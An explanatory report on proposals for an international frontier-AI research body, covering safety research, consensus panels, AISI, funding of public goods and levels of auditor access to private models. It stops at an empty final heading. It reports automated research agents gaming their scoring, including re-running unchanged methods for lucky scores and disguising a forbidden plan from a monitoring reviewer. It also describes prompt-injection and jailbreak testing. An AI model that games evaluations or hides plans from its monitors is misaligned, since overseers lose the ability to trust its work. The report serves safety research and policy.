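# What an international frontier-AI research body would do: safety research, scientific consensus and access to models

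## The proposal and its three functions

An international frontier-AI research body is a proposed public institution through which several countries would collaborate on the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Proposals vary widely, but most give the body one or more of three functions: researching how to make these systems safe, assessing what scientists agree on about them, and widening access to them for people who cannot build their own. The idea is often called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. No institution performs all three functions, though by late 2026 several organisations do part of each.

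The argument for doing this work internationally starts from the fact that the effects of AI cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that people in one country can misuse a model built in another, so a state's own regulation may fail to protect it. States that fear losing a technological race also have reason to regulate too little. The paper also raises the concern that some countries might gain nothing from AI, because many of the societies that could benefit most lack the money, infrastructure or training to use it, and companies may not design or price their products for them.

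### Terms

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models date quickly. In 2023, Ho and colleagues wrote that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. An institution that takes several years to negotiate and build will therefore face a different technology when it opens from the one its founders had in mind.

A model of this kind is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting the weights a little each time to improve the outputs. The finished weights are computer files, and anyone who has them can run the model, look inside it and train it further, including to remove its safeguards.

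Many frontier developers keep their models' weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The user sends an input to the developer's servers and gets the output back, so the developer can record requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can't do any of this to someone who has a copy of the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and use them on their own hardware, as CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* explains. The French company Mistral AI announced such a model in October 2026. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have copied it.

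Compute is the specialised chips and computing time needed to train and run a model. Very few countries have much of it. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the United States accounts for 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15 per cent.

Safety research aims to measure and reduce the harm AI systems may cause through misuse, error or the pursuit of unintended goals. Much of it consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, or tends to do, such as ignoring an instruction to stop. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, specialises in these tests.

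Two concepts, public goods from economics and dual-use technology from arms control, explain much of the disagreement about what such a body should share. A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists and that one person's use does not diminish. A published method for detecting a dangerous ability in a model is one example, since its developer pays for the work and rivals benefit for free. Ho and colleagues suspected that safety research would therefore be underfunded by default, and saw a common institution as a way to pool contributions. Dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Ho and colleagues gave the example of AI systems that speed up the search for new drugs but can also devise dangerous chemicals. Safety findings are mostly worth giving away, and a frontier model may be worth sharing too, but sharing a model makes its harmful uses available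 along with its good ones.

### Eight functions and four model institutions

Ho and colleagues, eleven authors from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, started from the work to be done, whereas most early proposals called for a copy of an existing organisation. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a short summary for general readers, lead author Ho (2023) granted that comparisons with aviation, particle physics and nuclear energy were a useful start, but held that AI would not closely resemble any of them. Ho argued that it made more sense to ask first which benefits and risks need international management, then which functions they call for, and only then which organisations could perform those functions.

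The paper identifies eight functions in two groups. The first group, research, development and diffusion, consists of conducting or supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing and enabling access to it. Besides providing models, enabling access includes building a country's absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, infrastructure and institutions it needs to benefit from a technology it can obtain. In the second group, rule-making and enforcement, an international body might set safety norms and standards, help countries implement them, monitor compliance, and control inputs such as chips, data and the models themselves.

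From these functions the authors assembled four model institutions, each with precedents:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help states to apply them and perhaps check that they comply.
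- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread access to them.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the compute and the models they need for technical safety research, on the pattern of CERN or the fusion project ITER.

Safety research, consensus-building and access to models are the core work of a research body. Building frontier models, the remaining research function, is better understood as a design choice, because the other three can go ahead without it. A safety laboratory can obtain models by agreement with their developers, an access programme can buy or license them, and an expert panel needs no model of its own.

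The way Ho and colleagues matched functions to objectives gives this division limited support. They rated each function against four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risk. They gave building frontier AI a "maybe" for three objectives and a "yes" for none, while consensus-building and access each received at least one "yes". International safety research received only a single "maybe", for safe development and use, because they thought it worthwhile only if it would speed up progress on safety or carry the results further. They did not regard the case for a joint safety laboratory as settled. Three of them worked for Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models such a laboratory would need.

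Rule-making needs a different kind of organisation, one with authority over companies or a treaty behind it. Regulators can still draw on a scientific consensus when they write standards, and Ho and colleagues suggested, more speculatively, that access to a shared model could be a reward for countries that join a system of rules.

### How the idea arose

The oldest call that Ho and colleagues cite is Nicolas Miailhe's 2018 proposal for an intergovernmental panel on AI. In 2021, after OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3, the German AI Association warned that Europe was becoming dependent on American models and asked for a shared laboratory, a "European CERN for AI", according to The Decoder. A 2022 Stanford white paper argued for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, and the US government was still exploring the idea a year later.

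Proposals multiplied in the spring and summer of 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The astronomer Martin Rees and two co-authors asked the G20 for an international panel on technological change. Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called in *The Economist* for an international AI agency. Three founders of OpenAI published a plan for governing "superintelligence", which Ho and colleagues grouped with proposals for a body that sets and monitors rules. Such a body is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Ian Hogarth, an investor who soon afterwards became the first chair of the British institute, wanted research in a controlled, centralised setting without a profit motive. The taxonomy of July 2023 was an attempt to classify these proposals.

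Governments went on to build something more modest. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and its successor in Seoul in May 2024 led to national safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada, but there was still no single global institution for research into safer AI. An international network then linked the institutes. By August 2025 its members also included Australia, France, Singapore, South Korea, the European Union and Kenya, the only African member, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025). Researchers also tried to agree on a common programme. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in April 2025 to discuss the priorities set out in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). These efforts didn't require a shared data centre or pooled staff, which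 probably helps explain why they came first.

Calls for larger institutions have continued, many of them for bodies that would make rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation, an inspection agency, a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and a US-led partnership of allies to develop the technology. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A body with those duties would have little need for a laboratory.

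### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

CERN does fundamental physics with machines that no single European country could afford, and its member governments pay for it. Advocates of a "CERN for AI" emphasise different parts of that description. In *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), the American research organisation RAND found no consistent view of the proposed body's form, function or purpose, and distinguished five concepts of it.

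Chatham House describes an international safety laboratory that would have its own computing infrastructure and privileged access to companies' models and training data. It would produce public goods such as tests and auditing tools, and would probably not own the most capable systems.

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had a different project in mind in February 2025 when she promised, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, to replicate CERN's success with "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres where researchers, entrepreneurs and investors would train very large models. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) put the new fund for them at €20 billion, part of a much larger sum the Commission hoped to attract for AI in general. Switzerland, which hosts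 CERN, might be excluded. A Commission spokeswoman said the initiative was normally for EU countries and called the reference to CERN symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*.

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is closer to an ordinary laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026, as Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced. A consortium of states will own the non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers and allocate computing time. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts its resources at more than €1 billion, not all of it cash, with an initial private commitment of €800 million over five years. The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics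 processors, the chips that do most AI computing. This is equivalent to roughly 11,400 processors running continuously. The planned research covers models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation. The founders speak of open science but have not yet decided how they will license the results or the models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* cites reliance on American and Chinese providers as the motive, which is similar to that of the German appeal of 2021, and expects work to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

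CERN's agreement with Mistral AI to build Flare, a model trained on particle collisions, is a physics project that uses AI and is separate from the proposal.

### Who does part of the work in late 2026

In safety research, the British AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that a minister confirmed in October 2026 that the agency was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Earlier reports had said that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, so the arrangement depends on both the companies and a foreign government.

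Two groups produce consensus assessments, reports in which appointed experts state what the evidence supports, how firmly, and where they disagree. The United Nations' new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. It covers seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms, and its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out in February and had senior advisers from universities in Europe, the Americas and China. AISI and the Montreal institute Mila supplied the secretariat for an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2023 taxonomy, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel.

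Existing bodies provide access less consistently. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the European Union, participating European states and private partners, offers access to supercomputers and "AI factories", according to the OECD's *Declaration of Cooperation on AI*. Current AI, a non-profit that eleven governments backed at its launch, promotes open technologies for public benefit, as Euronews (2025) reported.

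| Function | Inputs | Output | Users | Who does part of it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Researchers, compute, access to companies' models | Evaluations, safeguards, published findings | Developers, regulators, other researchers | AISI and other national institutes |
| Scientific consensus | Independent experts, published research, evidence from companies | Consensus assessments | Governments and the public | UN scientific panel; *International AI Safety Report* |
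| Access for public benefit | Models or licences, compute, training, local infrastructure | AI systems that people can obtain and use | Researchers, public services and firms without their own | EuroHPC within Europe; Current AI |
| Building frontier models (design choice) | Compute on the largest scale, data, engineers, security | A model under the body's own control | The body's researchers and member states | Mainly private companies; EFAI plans to start in 2027 |

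## Carrying out safety research

Safety research starts from a worry about AI systems and should end with a finding or method that others can use. Suppose an international body wants to know whether a model will follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page that a user asks it to summarise, a weakness called prompt injection. Its researchers first have to choose something to measure, such as how often the model sends the user's private data to a stranger when the page contains instructions to do so. They need engineers to build the test pages, security specialists who know what real attackers would try, and enough compute to run the model many times, because it can respond differently to the same input. After a first round of tests to establish a baseline, they retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, and run the tests again.

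The number of successful attacks may fall only because the model has learned to recognise the test pages, or because it now ignores legitimate instructions as well. The researchers therefore try new kinds of page, measure whether the model still does its ordinary work, and ideally ask another team to repeat the experiment. Developers need the code and training data from this work, while governments need to know how serious the weakness is, how sure the researchers are and whether a remedy exists. If the researchers have found an attack that nobody can yet block, they may have to warn developers before publishing.

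### The AI Safety Project

The AI Safety Project, one of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues proposed, would carry out safety research on a very large scale. It would have compute, its own engineers and access to companies' models, and would bring together experts in AI, safety and related fields. They would measure dangerous abilities and unreliable behaviour, develop training methods that reduce them, and work out how to secure and monitor models in use.

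Ho and colleagues did not think the Project had to be an intergovernmental organisation like CERN or ITER. They expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, because countries differ in how seriously they take the risks. Membership would widen later, so that developers and governments elsewhere would recognise the results. The Project would publish what it learned about safety. Member states could jointly own its other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

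A prestigious institution with plenty of compute might speed up safety research by attracting able people who would otherwise work on something else, and by bringing researchers into one community where they would share results faster. Ho and colleagues did not estimate how much faster the work would go. They worried that companies might refuse the Project adequate access to their models, and that the Project might take safety experts away from those companies.

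### Paying for a public good

Ho and colleagues suggested, only in a footnote, that safety research may be underfunded because it is a public good, but they did not measure any shortfall.

Suppose a piece of research costs 100 and each of five states would gain 30 from the results. A state that paid for it alone would lose 70, so none does. If all five split the cost equally, each would pay 20 and come out 10 ahead, but each would do better still if the others paid. Four states can cover the cost at 25 each and still come out 5 ahead, while the fifth gets its 30 for nothing. If only three paid, each would lose money, because its share would be more than 33. An international body can help with an agreement that takes effect only once enough states have signed. If the agreement requires four states and exactly four sign, none of them can drop out without losing the research.

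If one state instead gains 120 rather than 30, perhaps because it expects to be the main target of attacks, it will pay the full 100 itself and keep a surplus of 20. If it publishes the results, the other four states gain 30 each. An international body is no longer needed to fund this research, and the other states have little reason to contribute because they know that this state would go ahead without them.

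A common fund may still be useful for work that the large state would not fund alone. Suppose a second project also costs 100 but is worth half as much to everyone, 60 to the large state and 15 to each of the other four. No state would pay for it alone, although the total benefit is 120. If the large state put in 50 and the others 12.5 each, all five would gain.

| Invented case | Cost | Benefit to the first state | Benefit to each of the other four | Total benefit | Does any state pay alone? |
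|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal states | 100 | 30 | 30 | 150 | No |
| One state with more at stake | 100 | 120 | 30 | 240 | Yes, the first |
| A second, less valuable project | 100 | 60 | 15 | 120 | No |

All of this assumes that the large state publishes its results. If it keeps them secret, the other four states get nothing from its spending and, with 120 at stake between them, have reason to pay for their own research.

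A company, like a large state, can benefit enough from safety research to fund it even when others benefit too. A developer that would lose customers if its model leaked their data has good reason to pay for work on prompt injection, even if its rivals read the paper. The case for public money is stronger where no single developer or state gains much, as with tests in languages that have few paying users. It is also strong for independent checks on companies' claims about their own models, because companies have little reason to fund such checks and outsiders would have trouble trusting them if they did.

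### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain comes closest to paying for this research alone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million, which is almost two years of funding at that rate. It also has priority access to national computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, but other researchers use those facilities too, so the sum is a poor guide to how many chips AISI can use at once.

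Other early institutes had far less funding and staff. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) put the American institute's funding at $10 million for 2024/25 and its staff at around a dozen. It also found that AISI and its American and Japanese counterparts had no regulatory powers. AISI can tell a developer about a weakness but can't order the developer to fix it.

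Several of AISI's research programmes measure dangers, examining how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks, how far they can influence people's views, and whether they can copy themselves or do AI research on their own. Others work on remedies by testing safeguards against misuse, trying to make systems behave as intended (alignment), and studying how people could oversee a system that is already somewhat misaligned (control). AISI has also released many of its testing tools, including Inspect, for other researchers to use and build on.

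The AI Security Institute has published a comparison of the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Two models in one field can't establish a general rule, but the result gives governments a rough idea of how long it takes for a hacking ability found in closed models to appear in open ones. A research body would have about that long to find a defence and pass it on.

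AISI has also run large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive and published the results in *Science*. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

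The institute also gives grants to outside researchers through its Alignment Project. Its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and Amazon's cloud-computing business, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and the AI Security Institute had announced a first group of 60 projects. The Alignment Project is a small version of the common fund in the invented example, and its contributors set it up without a treaty or a new laboratory.

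### The international network

The network that links AISI with its counterparts had ten members in August 2025. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). The new name omits the word "safety". The Trump administration also left the word out when it renamed the American member the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*).

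The members do not all have the same job. Araujo and colleagues pointed out that the EU's AI Office both evaluates models and regulates the European market, and that France put more weight on innovation than the first institutes did. Such differences make it harder to run a joint programme, though they needn't prevent members from agreeing on how to test a model. Some individual members have worked together. For example, the British and Canadian institutes both funded the Alignment Project.

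Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, called the network one of the most tangible achievements of the international AI summits. But she complained that policymakers still lacked verified measurements, evaluations and technical standards, and suggested linking the institutes with the UN scientific panel to decide what to measure and how. Developing common measurements would take fewer resources than building a common laboratory. It would also help such a laboratory, because researchers can't tell whether another country's method works better than their own until they score both in the same way.

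Meanwhile, on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening the capabilities and expertise of Britain's institute, AISI, to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Other countries could get some of the benefits of an international laboratory at Britain's expense, but they would have no vote on AISI's research priorities, and a later British government could withdraw the offer. The invented example leaves out the fact that a state that funds research alone also chooses the research questions.

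### Taking researchers away from the companies

Safety researchers may do their best work close to the people who build the models. Ho and colleagues worried that a separate body would pull researchers away from the systems they were trying to make safe and leave developers without enough safety expertise. They suggested dual appointments, which would let researchers keep their posts at companies while also working for the Project, or advisory roles, which would take less of their time. They thought the problem might also shrink if safety became an established practice separate from research and development.

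Public bodies can attract such people. Senior figures at the AI Security Institute (AISI) have included former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The move did not cut them off from development, because AISI works closely with companies. It is much harder to tell whether the companies' safety work suffered when they left, since outsiders cannot see what they would have done had they stayed.

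Dual appointments suit some kinds of research better than others. A company's employee can develop a training method with the engineers who will use it, but has a conflict of interest in judging whether the company's next model is safe to release. Araujo and colleagues reported that critics already worry that close relations with industry could affect the institutes' impartiality. Shared staff would increase that risk. A research body could reserve its evaluations for people with no current tie to a developer and use dual appointments for other research. It could also avoid the problem through grants like those of the Alignment Project, which can support researchers who remain at their own institutions.

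The objection is strongest if the number of safety researchers is fixed. Ho and colleagues hoped that the Project would attract people from other fields. They did not consider that AI systems might soon do some of the research.

### Automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how far AI systems can already carry out safety research. The researchers set AI agents to find training methods that correct faults in other models. An agent is a model that carries out a long task in many steps, searching the web and writing and running code as it goes. The team came from the University of California, Berkeley, Anthropic's fellowship programme and Anthropic itself, which develops the Claude models.

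The agents worked on ten faults, most of them one at a time:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards;
- prompt injection;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, in this case making claims that a given source does not support;
- social bias;
- violations of privacy;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants;
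- concealing uncertainty.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or using test data. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked their code before each run.

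The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on a benchmark, a standard test with a numerical result:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A hypothetical model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each fault and combined the shares of the gap closed with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the corresponding root (the cube root for three benchmarks). A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving on one easy test. The team also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

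For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all cases they reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. Correcting one fault can worsen another, so in a separate experiment two groups of 12 agents spent a week trying to reduce all ten together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, and succeeded in both models.

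For comparison, the team recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The team implemented these ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Human guidance did not help the agents, which did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 where they chose their own direction.

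Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the contest was uneven. The agents made progress by revising their ideas after seeing the results, but the people submitted theirs once and could not revise them. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Experienced researchers would probably have fixed some of those failures with a second try. Specialists at leading companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better from the start.

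Even so, the agents cost much less than the human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training.

The agents sometimes cheated. A second monitor found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that the team reported came from these attempts. However, the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the agents were not trying very hard to hide it.

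Public benchmarks already existed for such faults, but much alignment research has no comparable benchmarks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this research includes important "fuzzy" tasks, many of which people find hard to supervise. Automated researchers could then produce a convincing case that the next model was safe, with critical errors that neither people nor other agents noticed, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, is a co-author of the paper. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction and limit their claims to faults that researchers can measure.

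### Staff, compute and access

When a problem has a good test, a small team with automated researchers can now try far more ideas than a large team could by hand, so headcount matters less there than it did in 2023. The agents did not need much compute either. 150 training runs of 30 minutes each take 75 hours on one chip, plus the time for scoring, and many universities could manage that. Faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days would take much more compute to study, because each attempt needs a long run. Chen and colleagues expect safety research to struggle to keep pace with capabilities on such problems. A body with a large computing centre would have a real advantage in studying them.

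Access to models is harder to buy. The main experiments needed only open-weight models, but another used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of the training Anthropic uses to make its products behave well. An agent running on a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on this early version for about 60 hours. The agent used about 2,400 training examples to bring its score in simulated conversations covering the ten faults to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The agent was optimising for the same kind of test that produced the final score, so the figures do not show that the two versions were almost equally safe in general. The experiment is still the closest of these to the work a frontier safety laboratory would want to do, and no outside body could have run it without Anthropic's cooperation. A laboratory that relied on commercial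 agents to do its research would depend on a developer for those too.

People still have to decide what to test and judge results that no benchmark can settle. The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature survey in a trial on the same fault, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though they ran each version only once. Methods developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to others, so experts have to build several good tests for each new fault before automated researchers can make much progress on it. Every developer can then use those tests for free, which makes them a better candidate for international funding than the search for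 training methods, which Anthropic has already shown it is willing to pay for.

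## Getting researchers access to private models

A research body needs the owner's permission to test a private model, and the kind of access it gets limits what its researchers can learn. Someone who can only send inputs to a model may discover that it gives dangerous answers, but can't examine the model's internals to find the cause, or check whether the developer already knew. The usual compromise is structured access, in which the owner gives chosen people defined kinds of access under technical and legal limits.

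### Four levels of access

Researchers classify access by how much an outsider can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls a model "black box" if an auditor sees only its inputs and outputs, and "white box" if its inner workings are fully open. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also considers information about the model and the time allowed for testing. A research body would have four levels of access to choose from.

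| Access | What researchers can do | What they still can't do | Main risks to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Compare answers, look for ways past the safeguards | Measure what the safeguards hide | Few beyond those any customer poses |
| API with safeguards removed or extra outputs | Measure dangerous abilities, test safeguards separately, retrain the model on chosen examples | Examine the model's internal activity in full | Misuse of an unprotected model, leaks of attack methods, clues to its design |
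| Weights and internal activity | Look for the causes of behaviour inside the model, search for hidden abilities | Trace behaviour back to decisions made in training | Theft or reconstruction of the weights |
| Training data, training records and staff | Trace faults to their origin, check the company's claims | Detect everything a determined company conceals | Loss of trade secrets, breaches of privacy or export law |

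Casper and colleagues use the example of testing whether a model changes its answers to suit its users' politics. Researchers can do this through the public API by asking the model the same questions as a conservative and then as a liberal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

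However, nobody can try every possible input, so testing can prove that a model is biased but can't rule it out. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass without correcting the fault. Dangerous abilities are harder to test for, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to. Researchers who try to get past the refusal may need legal protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "safe harbours" for people who do such work in good faith.

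A developer can solve part of the problem by offering testers a special API. The API may switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or provide a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse them. Britain's AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual safeguards. With the safeguards on, AISI might have learned only how well they worked. Both models completed a simulated attack on a fictional company's network, and GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had spent five months preparing the test.

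The special API can also return extra outputs. A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, and gives each candidate a probability before choosing. Suppose that, on one yes-or-no question, the model answers "yes" 50 per cent of the time to liberals and 52 per cent of the time to conservatives. If researchers see only the answers and collect *n* from each group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance is likely to shift it, is roughly

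√(0.5 / *n*)

They need about 5,000 answers from each group to bring this down to one percentage point, half the difference they are looking for. If the model answers in one word without reasoning first, they can get the same difference from the probabilities with one query per group.

Some developers also let outsiders retrain a model on their own examples, which can bring back abilities that safety training has suppressed. These kinds of access create more risk for the owner. A malicious tester could use the unprotected model in a real attack, and notes on how to defeat a safeguard would help criminals. The probabilities can also reveal details of the model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless judged that companies could already offer this level of access without serious security risks if they used ordinary technical and legal protections.

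Researchers who have the weights can study the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. In the political example, they could train a small program called a probe to predict the user's politics from the activations. If good probes all fail, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics and so can't be tailoring its answers to them. Casper and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence against tailoring than a set of balanced answers. A successful probe would be less conclusive, because a model may represent a user's politics without using that information in its answers.

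White-box access also lets researchers calculate how a small change in the input would alter the output, so they can search for harmful inputs systematically. Some of these inputs look like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to think of. But most of the evidence for these methods comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried full white-box access on a closed model. Companies have reason to be cautious, since someone might steal the weights.

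Training data, records and conversations with staff can help explain where a fault came from. For example, if the people whose judgements shaped the model all held similar political views, researchers would know which biases to look for. Access to the developer's code and settings can save weeks or months of work on retraining experiments. Records of computing use can reveal a model that the company never mentioned, which researchers could not discover by testing the models it supplied.

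These records contain much of what competitors would like to know, and may also include personal data. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls can restrict what foreign nationals may see, a particular difficulty for a body with international staff. An evaluator who works with several developers might carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

None of this access is much use if it lasts only a few days. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before its launch. SecureBio, an organisation that tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. But a longer period can delay a release,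 and the developer may change the model so much during testing that the results no longer apply.

Brundage and colleagues estimated, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit lasting several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one lasting months $1 million or more. Those sums are small compared with AISI's annual budget, so a well-funded public body would probably find it harder to get permission for an audit than to pay for one.

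### Examining a model without taking it away

Researchers can study a model's weights without taking a copy, for example by working at the company's offices on its monitored computers. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms" to show confidential information to a few people who take no part in related commercial decisions. Casper and colleagues compare these on-site visits by researchers to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They also say that a company's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on its secrets, because rival developers regularly try to hire them.

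Remote access would be more convenient for an international team. The owner could give researchers a mock model to develop an experiment on, then run the finished code on the real model and return the results. The weights would stay on the owner's servers. But a researcher might reconstruct some of the weights from the results of several harmless-looking experiments, so the owner needs a way to object to a request. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should then rule on the dispute. An international body could appoint a panel for this, with experts whom both sides accept.

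The test may also need to be kept secret from the developer. A secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a computer, can keep both the test and the model's weights secret. Before the test starts, the hardware produces a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in the enclave, which both parties can compare with the version they agreed on. The test then runs inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out. Brundage and colleagues describe an early trial with Anthropic and AISI, but it used only small systems not in commercial use.

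*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first such test of a proprietary frontier-class model. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, accepted that it could not inspect all the code, because removing the developer's proprietary methods would have taken too much engineering work. Its assurance still depended partly on trust. Larger models will also need enclaves that span many machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building similar protections into the hardware that runs AI.

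Enclaves suit a fixed test better than open-ended research. A scientist trying to understand a strange result wants to look at the details and change the experiment, and an enclave that releases only a score prevents this. For exploratory work, a supervised visit to the company is more practical for now.

### Agreements, embedded evaluators, legal powers and ownership

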